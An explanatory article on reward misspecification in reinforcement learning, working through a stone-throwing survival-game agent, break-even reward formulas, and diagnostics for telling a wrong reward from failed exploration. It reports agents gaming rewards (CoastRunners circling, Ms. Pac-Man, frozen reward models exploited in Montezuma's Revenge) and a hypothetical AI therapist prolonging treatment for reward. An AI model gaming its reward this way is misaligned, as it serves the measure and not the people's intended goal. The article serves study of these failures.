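# When frequent small rewards crowd out a large one in reinforcement learning

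## An agent paid to discard objects and to eat

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. The designer chooses which events earn a reward and how large each reward is. A common mistake is to put a small reward on something quick and repeatable and a large one on something slow, expecting the large reward to take priority. The agent often pursues the small reward instead, because it maximizes the total, and many small rewards can add up to more than a few large ones.

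A constructed example shows the problem at a size one can check by hand. An agent in a survival game has to keep itself fed. It starts in a camp full of sticks and stones, and food grows some distance away. The agent needs room in its pack to carry food, so the designer rewards it for clearing out the pack as well as for eating:

| Event | Steps it takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding an object | 1 | 1 |
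| Finding and eating a meal | 20 | 10 |
| Starving | – | 0 |

The agent can pick up a stone and throw it away again in a single step, so it never runs out of things to discard. If it starves, it reappears in the camp and the game continues.

The agent earns 10 points for each meal and 1 point for each object it discards. After training, it stands in the camp throwing stones away until it starves, reappears, and throws away more stones. A meal takes twenty times as long as a discard, so in 200 steps an agent that only eats gets through ten meals and collects 100 points, while an agent that only discards collects 200. The following pages call discarding a cheap action: it earns little each time, but the agent can repeat it quickly and reliably.

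The two rewards alone would not have revealed this, because the same numbers would have produced a well-fed agent if the food had grown close enough for a meal to take five steps. The designer had a sensible reason for rewarding discards, since a full pack gets in the way of eating. But discarding was only a means to a meal, and the designer rewarded it as an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a class of environments in which reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to this confusion.

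Trained agents have done much the same thing in real projects. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising machine behaviour, many of them first-hand. One concerns a set of small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, where the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields, so the agents learned to leave those units alive, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again. Another concerns NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and carry it back to the surface. Hardly any agent manages this, so researchers commonly train on the game score, which increases when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

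### States, policies and returns

An agent's state is the situation it is in. For the stone-throwing agent, this is its position, the contents of its pack and its hunger. In each state the agent chooses an action, such as walking, discarding or eating, and the game returns a reward and a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always discard" and "always go and get the next meal" are both policies.

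To compare policies, one needs a single number for each. That number is the return, the sum of all rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ is the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* interprets a discount factor of 0.9 as a 0.1 chance that the agent leaves the game at any step. The discount factor can also be read as a preference for rewards that come sooner.

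Suppose the discount factor in the survival game is 0.99. Discarding forever then has a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which equals 100. The first meal arrives on the twentieth step, so its discounted value at the start is 10 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 8.3. Eating one meal after another has a return of about 45. Mixing the two is also worse than always discarding, because each trip for food replaces twenty discards, worth about 18 points when the trip begins, with a meal worth about 8.3. "Always discard" is therefore the optimal policy, meaning the one with the highest return under the given reward and discount factor.

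Discounting does little harm in this example because twenty steps is not long, but over longer stretches it can nearly erase a reward. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) reports on an agent that OpenAI researchers trained to play Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building things from them. The agent received 8/3 of a point for each diamond and 1/20 of a point for each wooden plank, up to twenty planks. The discount factor was 0.999. After making the iron pickaxe needed to mine a diamond, human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find one, and 0.999 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.00005. If an agent that has just made the pickaxe takes that long, the diamond is worth about 0.0001 of a point to it. One more plank, if still rewarded, is worth roughly four hundred times as much.

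The researchers had anticipated part of this. They expected that an agent rewarded for each of twenty planks but for only one crafting table might concentrate on planks and neglect the table, so they set the reward per plank low.

### How the agent learns what an action is worth

The calculation above uses rules that the agent doesn't know. At the start, it doesn't know that food exists, that eating it gives a reward of 10, or that a meal takes twenty steps. It has to estimate the value of its actions from the rewards it happens to receive.

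Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is a simple method for doing this. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of a state and an action. The entry, or Q-value, estimates the return from taking that action in that state and choosing the best actions from then on. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this formula, s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward received and s′ is the next state. "max Q(s′, a′)" is the highest entry in the table for that next state. The expression in brackets is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the old one in the table. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that difference the agent adds to the old value in each update.

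Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the entry for discarding in the camp is 40. The agent throws away a stone, receives 1 and stays in the camp, where the highest entry is still 40. The reward plus the discounted highest entry is 1 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.6, which is 0.6 above the current entry. The agent closes half of this gap, so the new entry is 40.3. With enough repetitions, the entry rises slowly towards 100, where the gap is zero because 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. This is the return that the formula gave for discarding forever.

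At the beginning, every entry is zero. The first discard raises its own entry to 0.5. The first step towards food leaves its entry at zero, because it earns no reward and leads to a state whose entries are also all zero. If the agent still reaches food by chance, the update changes only the entry for the last action, eating, which rises to 5. On the second trip, the entry for the step just before eating rises to 0.5 × 0.99 × 5, or about 2.5. The value of the meal moves back by one step per trip, so the agent has to complete the trip twenty times before the entry for leaving the camp reflects the food at all.

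It is unlikely to do so. A Q-learning agent usually takes the action with the highest entry and only occasionally tries another at random, and after the first stone, discarding has the highest entry in the camp. Random choices rarely find a long path. With four actions available and only one right choice at each step, an agent choosing at random gets all twenty steps right about once in a trillion attempts.

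Modern systems reduce this problem. They replace the table with a neural network, which applies what it learns in one state to similar states, and many assign credit over more than one step at a time. The Minecraft agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* was also first trained to imitate human players, so it didn't have to explore from scratch. Still, an agent tends to learn the value of a quick reward well before that of a delayed one.

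### The reward the designer wrote and the result the designer wanted

The table at the start lists the written reward, which is the reward function the designer gives the learner. The designer wants the agent to stay fed, and the task metric measures how well it does. Here, the task metric is the share of steps on which the agent has eaten within the last fifty steps. An agent that keeps eating scores close to 100%, while the stone-thrower scores zero. The agent never receives the task metric during training, so a bad score doesn't change the Q-table.

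The danger of starving does not close the gap in the example, because an agent that dies reappears in the camp. The Minecraft agent likewise dropped its belongings on death, reappeared near its starting point, and played on. If the designer changes the rule so that 200 steps without a meal end the game for good, an agent that only discards has a return of about 87, still far above the 45 for eating constantly. An agent does better than both if it discards for 180 steps, fetches a meal in the last twenty, and starts again, for a return of about 98. This agent stays alive indefinitely, but the designer wanted more than survival, and the agent has eaten recently on only a quarter of its steps.

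Researchers study such gaps by deliberately keeping the two measures separate. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes experiments in which an agent trains on one reward, the "proxy", and researchers score its behaviour with another, the "true reward". These correspond to the written reward and the task metric. The paper covers nine faulty rewards in four settings, including traffic control and blood glucose regulation. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used a similar separation on language models, converting a set of classic safety tests for reinforcement learners into text. Without any training on these tasks, the models scored well on the reward they could observe but poorly on a hidden safety objective.

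*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) introduces the subject with King Midas, as lecturers often do. The king wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. The story is a good warning about careless wishes, but Midas is a slightly misleading model for the stone-thrower. His wish left out food, whereas the designer of the survival game included food in the written reward and gave it the largest number.

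A reward can be designed to stay closer to the metric. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) describes an agent in a grid of nine squares that has to keep its battery charged. When the agent takes food, its reward depends on its battery level rather than on the food itself. Using a method related to Q-learning, the agent learned to survive longer and longer, while an agent acting at random never lasted more than 25 steps. The grid is tiny and has no easy action, like discarding, that competes with eating, so the result gives little evidence about whether such a reward would still work if there were one.

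### Two explanations for the same behaviour

Someone who watches the agent throw stones but has never seen the table of rewards could suspect two quite different problems.

One possibility is that the written reward favours discarding. In that case, the reward is misspecified because it ranks behaviours differently from the task metric, and the agent learned the optimal policy for it.

The other is an exploration failure, in which eating earns more under the written reward but the agent settles on discarding because it tried eating too rarely to learn its value. This could produce the same behaviour. Suppose the reward for a meal rises from 10 to 30. The return from eating constantly goes up to about 136, against 100 for discarding, so an agent with the optimal policy would now eat. But a Q-learning agent that has never completed a trip for food has the same table entries as before, so it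 still stands in the camp and throws stones.

*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which presents a tool for teaching reinforcement learning, gives a classroom example in which an agent heads for a pit. When the reward for reaching the pit is 5, the agent goes there because its training was inadequate, but when the reward is 20, the pit is the best choice.

The best-known real case of a wrong reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. As Dharna and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent on the game's score, which includes points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players. It also scored more than any boat could by completing the course in the normal way, so circling was the better policy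 under that reward. DeepMind (2020) likewise says that the reward for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy.

The Minecraft agent's failure is closer to an exploration failure. A glitch in the game's recipe book let the agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The agent still received the reward for the item but could not use it, and without a usable crafting table it could not go on to make a pickaxe. One version of the agent got stuck there, but another, which had first imitated only the opening minutes of human play, did not. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent which reaches the later, more highly rewarded items often enough will abandon the glitch, because the glitch yields less reward overall. If they are right, real crafting was the better strategy under the reward function despite the bug, and the stuck agent had not learned enough to get the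 larger reward.

The NetHack agents are harder to classify. Their score rewards going deeper as well as killing monsters, so an agent that could survive on the lower levels might have scored higher by descending. We can't tell from watching the agents camp whether camping was the best policy under the score or only the best they had found.

One can calculate which policy the written reward favours for the stone-thrower by comparing the actual reward for discarding with the break-even reward, the size at which repeated discarding is worth exactly as much as pursuing meals. The right repair depends on the result. With a meal at 10 points, longer training only reinforces the stone-throwing, so the designer has to change the reward. The reward already favours eating when a meal is worth 30 points, and raising the reward for a meal further does not help an agent that has never eaten.

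## Calculating when the small reward wins

Before training began, the designer of the survival game could have predicted the stone-throwing from four numbers: the reward for a discard (r), the reward for a meal (R), the number of steps a meal takes (T) and the discount factor (γ). From here on, the reward is 1 for a meal and 0.1 for a discard, instead of 10 and 1. This divides every return by ten, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

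### Deriving the break-even reward

An agent that discards on every step receives r, then γr, then γ²r, and so on without end. Call the total D. Everything after the first discard is the same series one step later, so it is worth γD. That gives D = r + γD, and therefore

D = r / (1 − γ)

Eating follows the same pattern with a longer cycle. The first meal comes on step T, after T − 1 steps of discounting, so at the start it is worth Rγᵀ⁻¹. The agent then faces the same task again, T steps later. If E is the return from eating one meal after another, then E = Rγᵀ⁻¹ + γᵀE, and

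E = Rγᵀ⁻¹ / (1 − γᵀ)

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a meal every twenty steps, D is 10 and E is about 4.5. These are the earlier returns of 100 and 45, divided by ten.

The break-even reward, r*, is the value of r at which D equals E:

r* = R(1 − γ)γᵀ⁻¹ / (1 − γᵀ)

Here the break-even reward for a discard is about 0.045, less than half the actual reward of 0.1. The designer could make eating optimal by lowering the discard reward below 0.045, or by keeping it at 0.1 and raising the meal reward above 2.2.

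Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by 1 − γ makes it easier to interpret:

r* = Rγᵀ⁻¹ / (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

The numerator is the value of one meal at the moment the agent sets out. The denominator has one term for each of the T discards the agent gives up to make the trip.

As γ approaches 1, every power of γ also approaches 1. The numerator becomes R and the denominator, a sum of T terms, becomes T, so the break-even reward tends to R/T, which is 0.05. With almost no discounting, one can therefore simply compare rewards per step. A meal gives 0.05 per step of the trip, and a discard gives 0.1. Ecologists use much the same rule for a predator that can eat small prey nearby or search for something bigger. The small prey is worth eating if it yields more energy per minute than the big prey does when search time is included.

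### How the discount factor changes the answer

The table keeps the discard at 0.1 and the meal at 1 every twenty steps, and varies only the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Return from discarding | Return from eating | Break-even reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.029 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 49.5 | 0.0495 |

The break-even reward rises with the discount factor but never exceeds 0.05. If the reward for discarding is 0.1, discarding is therefore optimal at every discount factor, and making the agent more patient will not stop the stone-throwing. If the reward is below 0.05, eating is optimal only when the agent is patient enough. At 0.04, for instance, eating is optimal when the discount factor is above about 0.978, and discarding is optimal below that.

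Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that such a threshold exists in any environment with finitely many states and actions. Above it, every policy that maximizes the discounted return also maximizes the average reward per step over an infinitely long run. So the quick comparison with R/T gives the right answer once the discount factor is high enough, though how high depends on the environment.

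Grand-Clément and Petrik note that some practitioners treat the discount factor as a technical setting, for example to make sure that the learning algorithm converges. Suppose the reward for a discard is 0.04, and a designer lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 because training is unstable. The optimal policy switches from eating to throwing stones, although the rewards have not changed.

An agent's "effective horizon", the number of steps ahead that matter to it, is 1/(1 − γ) as a rule of thumb. The horizon is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and ten when γ is 0.9, so the meal, twenty steps away, falls within the first but not the second. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) illustrates the effect with a fork where one branch gives a reward of 10 at once and the other gives 200 after four steps of discounting. At the fork, the large reward has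 a discounted value of 200γ⁴, which exceeds 10 only when γ is above about 0.47.

Their other fork shows that patience does not always favour the larger reward. One branch pays 10 at once. The other pays 50 a step later, then takes 50 away on the next step. At discount factors from 0.3 to 0.7 the second branch is better, but from 0.8 upwards the agent weighs the coming loss almost as heavily as the gain and takes the 10. In the survival game, a higher discount factor can only favour eating, because nothing bad follows a meal.

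Samiei and colleagues also trained agents to collect forty equal rewards from two clusters in a grid. A discount factor of about 0.94 worked best when the clusters were tight. The best value rose to about 0.97 when the rewards lay further apart, and it rose further when there were fewer rewards. This fits the formula, since a longer trip needs a longer horizon. But the best values in the main comparison were well short of 1, so a designer can't set the discount factor as high as possible and expect the agent to learn well.

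### Slower loops, time limits and failed trips

Many cheap actions take more than one step. The StarCraft II agents, for example, had to wait for shields to regrow. Suppose the stone-thrower has to walk to each stone, so that fetching and discarding it takes k steps. The return from repeating this loop is rγᵏ⁻¹ / (1 − γᵏ), and the break-even reward becomes

r* = Rγᵀ⁻ᵏ(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γᵀ)

As γ approaches 1, the break-even reward tends to Rk/T, which is 0.2 for a loop of four steps. At a discount factor of 0.99 it is about 0.18, so a discard that pays 0.1 is harmless. At 0.9 it falls to about 0.073, and the agent is better off with stones again.

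Time limits also change the calculation. Training programs often stop the game after a fixed number of steps and restart it. If the agent's task really ends there, the return covers only the rewards up to the limit. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that γ can then be set to 1, because the sum is finite. In a 200-step game without discounting, discarding earns 20 and eating earns 10. But the agent gets nothing for an unfinished trip, so a 39-step game has room for only one meal and a 19-step game has room for none. In the 19-step game, any positive reward for discarding wins.

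With a time limit, the best action depends on how much time is left. For example, if each discard earns 0.04, eating is better than discarding in a long game without discounting. But in a 30-step game, the best policy is to eat once and discard for the other ten steps, which earns 1.4, compared with 1.2 for discarding throughout. Setting out for food earns nothing once fewer than twenty steps remain.

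Pardo and colleagues tested this with Q-learning in a small grid that had two goals, one worth 50 points and the other 20. Each move subtracted 1 point, and the game stopped after three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there and otherwise stayed put. A different agent treated the cut-off as an interruption and added its estimate of what it could still have earned after the third step, instead of counting that as zero. That agent learned to head for the goal worth 50. If a designer cuts games short only to speed up training, the learner should include this estimate. Otherwise it learns to prefer whatever is close because the games are short.

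An agent can also settle on a steady small reward when another policy would yield a higher return. In one of the simulated movement tasks that Pardo and colleagues used, the reward included a bonus for staying alive. With γ set to 1, an agent that could not see the remaining time learned to stand in place and collect the bonus. Agents that could see the time learned to travel forward, so standing still looks like a failure of learning rather than the best policy under that reward.

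The formula so far assumes that every trip ends in a meal. If a trip takes T steps but finds food only with probability p, the average trip yields pR, and the break-even reward is also multiplied by p. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that finds food half the time has a break-even reward of about 0.023. A discard worth 0.04, which is safe when every trip succeeds, becomes the better choice once the success rate drops below about 88 percent. Working out which policy the written reward favours requires the success rate of the best foraging policy the agent could learn. An untrained agent fails far more often, so its early experience favours discarding even more strongly.

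The same kind of calculation applies to penalties. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on old video games, including Seaquest, a submarine game. They joined successive games into one, with a small penalty each time the player lost. The Seaquest agent never learned to return to the surface. Surfacing takes time away from shooting enemies, and the researchers explain that the reward from the extra shooting made up for the penalty. If surfacing takes s steps away from shooting and each step of shooting earns r, then without discounting the penalty must exceed about s × r to make surfacing worthwhile. The stone-thrower's incentives are even worse, because it receives no penalty for starving.

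### A Pac-Man agent that preferred the cheapest pills

A designer can work out T and p by hand for the survival game, but rarely for a larger one. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents in a way that makes the balance between rewards visible afterwards. Their agents played Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pills in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A few "power pills" turn the ghosts blue for a short time, during which the player can eat them too. The rewards were:

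| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eating an ordinary pill | 1 |
| Eating a power pill | 5 |
| Eating blue ghosts one after another | 20, 40, 80, 160 |
| Dying | −10 |

The agent learned a separate Q-value for each of these four kinds of reward and chose the action with the highest sum. Each Q-value estimates all the future reward of one kind, so it reflects both the reward's size and how often the agent can collect it. With the rewards in the table, the agent concentrated on ordinary pills, which give the smallest reward. Septon and colleagues attribute this to the large number of ordinary pills in the maze.

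Altering this preference took large changes to the rewards. To get an agent that favoured power pills, the researchers cut every other reward to a hundredth of its size, so a power pill was worth 500 times as much as an ordinary one. To get an agent that favoured ghosts, they multiplied the ghost rewards by ten and divided the pill rewards by ten, which made the first ghost worth 2,000 times as much as an ordinary pill, up from 20 times. Even so, the Q-values for ghosts and ordinary pills differed only slightly.

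The number of pills may be only part of the explanation. The maze has four power pills, and a player who caught all four ghosts after each one would collect 1,200 points from ghosts alone. A very good player might therefore earn more by hunting ghosts, even under the original rewards. An agent that seldom catches a ghost has a low p for that reward, so its Q-value for ghosts will be low even if a better hunter would do well. The Q-values estimate what the trained agent will collect under its own policy, so we can't tell from them whether eating ordinary pills was optimal.

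Separate Q-values are still useful for finding out what drives an agent. In a test with 159 participants, people who saw charts of these values identified the Pac-Man agents' priorities better than people who watched video clips of the agents playing.

### Food already in hand

The calculation so far explains why an agent doesn't set out for food, but not why an agent that is holding food doesn't eat it.

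Suppose the stone-thrower has a meal in its hand and can eat it in one step. Eating and then discarding forever gives a return of 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, compared with 10 for never eating. Throwing one stone before eating gives about 10.89, slightly less than eating at once. A learner that maximizes its return eats whenever the meal's reward is larger than what it could get by discarding in the time that eating takes. If eating takes one step, R only has to be larger than r.

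The break-even formula also covers longer delays if T is the number of steps until the agent has eaten. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.1 per discard, and stones always within reach, the agent pursues a meal that takes up to nine steps and ignores one that takes longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is seven steps. A discard reward that is set too high can therefore keep the agent from searching for food, even though it still eats food within reach.

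This suggests putting food in the trained agent's hand as a test. If a wrong weight is the problem, the agent should eat and then go back to its stones. An exploration failure could look the same, since Q-learning learns the value of the last step before a reward long before it learns the value of the trip. But if the agent refuses the food, the relative size of the two rewards is not enough to explain why. The agent may never have tried eating, or it may be unable to perceive the food. The program may also fail to deliver the reward for a meal, or clip large rewards to the size of small ones.

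That conclusion depends on what happens after the meal, because the time that eating takes includes all the time before the agent can start discarding again. If eating puts the agent to sleep for thirty steps, the agent gives up thirty more discards. Eating and then going back to stones is then worth about 8.3, compared with 10 for ignoring the food, so refusing the food is optimal.

### When the means pays better than the end

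*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* builds its central example on this kind of delay. The environment has three states. In the "common state", the agent receives nothing and usually has to wait a long time, because each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the "instrumental goal", a necessary stage where it loses 1 point. From there it can stay or move to the "terminal goal", where it receives a large reward, M, before returning to the common state.

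Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99 points, so an agent that always moves on averages about 0.97 points per step. Now suppose the designer raises the reward for the instrumental goal from −1 to 5, a twentieth of the final prize, to encourage the agent to reach it. An agent that stays there collects 5 points per step, while one that keeps moving collects 105 per round, or about 1.03 per step. The optimal policy under the new reward is to go to the instrumental goal and never leave. Under the original reward, this policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

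The paper's proof gives the exact break-even reward for the instrumental goal, which is εM/(1 + ε) when the common state gives no reward. With these numbers it is about 0.99. This is again R/T, since the agent gives up 101 steps at the instrumental goal for each prize of 100. A reward of one twentieth of the prize exceeds the break-even value whenever ε is below 1/19, however large the prize is.

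*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* examines whether a small error in the reward does only a little damage. It uses a number, β, to measure how far a written reward confuses means with ends. The written reward for a state is a weighted average of the state's true reward, with weight 1 − β, and the state's value, with weight β. The value is the total reward that the best policy can expect to collect from that state onwards, relative to that policy's long-run average. If β is 0, the written reward equals the true reward and there is no confusion.

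The main theorem is that for any β above zero, the optimal policy under the written reward stays at the instrumental goal if the prize M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof shows that ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are sufficient. For a blend with 10 percent value, a prize of 1,000 and an ε of 0.03 meet both conditions. The instrumental goal is one step away from the prize, so its value is about 940 points higher than the common state's. A tenth of that raises its written reward from −1 to about 93. Staying there then gives about 93 per step, while going round for the prize averages about 31.

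The theorem covers only this three-state environment. For more complicated ones, the paper offers two warning signs without a general proof:

- Some states pay a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states lead towards a high reward and are easy to visit often, but what the agent gets there is worth far less than average by the designer's own measure.

The survival game has both, since meals are twenty steps apart and the agent can discard at any moment without becoming less hungry. Hungry Thirsty, a small test game, also pairs a means with an end, since the agent has to drink before it can eat.

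The paper's main practical example comes from experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained a neural network to predict the reward instead of giving their agents the game score. The network learned from comparisons between short clips of play, made by people or by a program standing in for them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the learned reward was high at the top of the ladder because reaching it made later success more likely. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In another game, Private Eye, it paced back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him.

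The ladder case is more extreme than the survival game because, as the paper describes it, the game ends when the player completes the level. The agent can therefore collect the final reward, R, only once, but it can collect the reward for standing on the ladder on every step. Even if the final reward is one step away, standing still is better when the ladder reward is more than R(1 − γ) per step, where γ is the discount factor. This threshold is one hundredth of R when γ is 0.99 and one thousandth when γ is 0.999, so for a final reward that the agent can collect only once, making the agent more patient makes the problem worse.

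The paper describes a similar problem with a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward comes partly from getting patients to resist a compulsion for a short time. A cured patient no longer needs treatment and brings in no further reward. The policy that earns the most reward might therefore be to ask for the same short exercise again and again.

Learning the reward from comparisons can also distort the relative sizes of rewards. As Ibarz and colleagues explain, someone who prefers a reward of 11 to 10 gives the same answer as someone who prefers 100 to 10. They report that in Seaquest the comparisons didn't capture how much more the player earns by rescuing divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting enemies. In Pong and Breakout, the human judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes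 get more of the learned reward by missing the ball and collecting an easy hit when play restarted.

The researchers also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, the new agents found behaviour that the frozen model rated more and more highly while their game scores collapsed. When judges kept comparing fresh clips during training, they could mark down such behaviour as soon as it became common. Scores still dropped at times in those runs, but the researchers found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

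## Telling a wrong reward from a search that stopped too soon

A designer can use the break-even formula to work out which policy earns the most under a reward, but a trained agent may not have found that policy. Suppose two survival games differ only in the reward for a discard, which is 0.1 in one and 0.04 in the other. In both games, a meal takes twenty steps and earns 1 point, and the discount factor is 0.99. After training, both agents stand in the camp and throw stones.

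| | Discard earns 0.1 | Discard earns 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Return from discarding | 10 | 4 |
| Return from eating | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of time fed | 0% | 0% |
| What went wrong | The reward favours discarding | The agent never learned to eat |

In a game too complicated for the formula, the designer can identify which of these problems the agent has in five steps: log where the reward comes from, compare the return with the task metric, work out the best policy under the written reward, compare it with the learned policy, and restart the agent close to a meal.

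### Logging the reward and checking it against the metric

The log should list each kind of reward separately, with the number of times the agent collected it. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 points per discard and 1 point per meal. Half-trained, it makes 800 discards and eats ten meals in 1,000 steps, so it earns 80 points from stones and 10 from food. A log of only the total, 90, would not show that almost nine tenths of the reward comes from stones.

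Counting the trips for food that the agent starts and finishes also helps tell the two problems apart. An agent that has eaten twice in a million steps has had almost no chance to learn what a meal is worth. If it has eaten thousands of times and still goes back to its stones, lack of experience is a less likely explanation. The teaching tool *Q-Learning Lab* also records whether each move was the agent's best guess or a random trial, so a student can see whether the agent ever reached the goal without relying on random moves.

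The next step is to plot the return and the task metric over training. If both stay low, the agent has probably learned very little, and the reward may be fine. If the return climbs while the metric stays flat, the agent is getting better at something the designer didn't ask for. That is a good reason to suspect the reward, but it doesn't prove the reward is wrong. The agent that gets 0.04 per discard also raises its return during training, from almost nothing to 4, as it learns to throw stones without pausing. To judge whether 4 is a good return, the designer has to know what other returns were possible.

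### Finding out what the best policy would earn

In a small game, value iteration can calculate the best policy exactly. It starts with a value of zero for every state. For each state, it then adds each action's reward to the discounted value of the next state and keeps the highest sum as the new value. It repeats this until the values stop changing. Value iteration uses the rules of the game rather than an agent's experience, so it takes the food into account even if an agent would rarely find it.

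Most games have too many states for this. The designer can instead write a short script that walks to the food and eats it, or record a person doing so, and calculate what that behaviour earns under the written reward, with the same discount factor and time limit. If a discard earns 0.04, the script earns 4.5 and the trained agent earns 4, which proves that the agent has not found the best policy. If a discard earns 0.1, the script still earns 4.5 but the agent earns 10, so the written reward is higher for throwing stones than for the behaviour the designer wanted.

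The script has to be reasonably good at the task. If it takes 25 steps to find each meal, its return is only about 3.5. Compared with the agent's higher return of 4 at 0.04 per discard, that would lead the designer to wrongly blame the reward.

Some differences between the learned policy and the best one matter more than others. In the standard version of its game, *Q-Learning Lab* compared the two state by state, counting any of several equally good moves as correct. After 50,000 games, the agent chose correctly in 98.5 percent of states on average. Its mistakes were in places far from the start that it rarely visited. Those mistakes have little effect on the result, whereas a wrong choice in the camp determines whether the agent eats at all.

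The comparison can also reveal both faults at once. In the version of the survival game where starving ends the game for good, an agent that only discards has missed the best policy, which is to fetch a meal just before it starves. That policy still leaves the agent hungry most of the time. Better exploration would raise the return and keep the agent alive, but the designer would still have to fix the reward.

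### Starting the agent closer to the food

If the designer can't tell what the best policy is, the remaining option is to change where the agent starts. An agent with either problem may eat food that is already in its hands, so a single test from that point won't tell the two problems apart. The designer can let the agent keep learning from there, then move the starting point back towards the camp a few steps at a time.

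The two agents should then behave differently. With stones always within reach, the agent that gets 0.1 per discard should give up on food once its starting point is ten or more steps from the food. For the agent that gets 0.04, food is worth fetching from up to 22 steps away. That agent should still go for food when it starts from the camp, because it has already learned every shorter trip. If it does, the search caused the original failure. The test needs a simulator that can start the game in any state, which rules out many physical robots.

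### A pit worth 5 and a pit worth 20

*Q-Learning Lab* shows how easy this diagnosis is to get wrong. Its game is played on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the bottom right, eight moves away. Two squares are walls and two are pits, and each pit is four moves from the start. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and ends the game. Falling into a pit also ends the game, and the agent normally loses 10 points. It loses 0.1 points on every other move, and the discount factor is 0.95.

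A student can edit these numbers, and might first make the pit worth 5 points. With that change, the agent learned to go to a pit in 10 out of 10 runs. Value iteration shows that the best policy still goes to the goal, even though the agent appears to be exploiting the new reward perfectly. After discounting and subtracting the move penalties, the goal is worth 10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.60, or about 6.38, and the pit is worth 5 × 0.95³ − 0.29, or about 4.0. The agent missed the goal because the pit is closer and ends the game, so it hardly ever got far enough to learn what the goal was worth.

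With these distances, the pit is the better choice only if its reward is above 7.774 points. At 20 points it is worth about 16.86, far more than the goal. The agent again went to the pit in all 10 runs, and this time the pit was the better choice under the written reward.

The tool's creator, Ekkachai Jueng, admits first misreading the 5-point case as reward hacking, the exploitation of a badly written reward. Ten identical runs make that mistake more likely, but their agreement is weak evidence of which fault is present, because repeating the experiment with the same learner and starting point also repeats the same failure to explore. More random moves during training might well fix the 5-point case. In the standard game, an agent that moved entirely at random while training still learned the best route. At 20 points, better exploration could only strengthen the agent's preference for the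 pit.

### Estimates that lag behind

The agent in the 5-point game rarely reached the goal. An agent can also reach the better reward and still go back to the worse one, because one success may not raise its estimate enough.

In a simplified game, the agent makes a single choice. It can discard an object for 0.1 points or go for a meal worth 0.8 after discounting. Both entries in its value table start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first meal raises the entry for eating by a tenth of the gap between 0 and 0.8, to 0.08. If the agent has already discarded many times, the entry for discarding is close to its true value of 0.1, so the agent goes back to discarding even though it has just received eight times as much for eating.

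A second meal would raise the entry for food to 0.152, enough for the agent to prefer food, but the agent now makes that trip only by accident. If it sets out and finds nothing, the entry drops to 0.072. An agent that finds its first meal before its sixteenth discard will choose food again at once, because the entry for discarding doesn't pass 0.08 until then.

One fix is to give early experiences more weight. *Q-Learning Lab* did this when it tested its agent's accuracy. The first experience of an action set the entry outright, and later ones changed it less and less. With that rule, a single meal would give an estimate of 0.8, but an unlucky first trip would also count in full.

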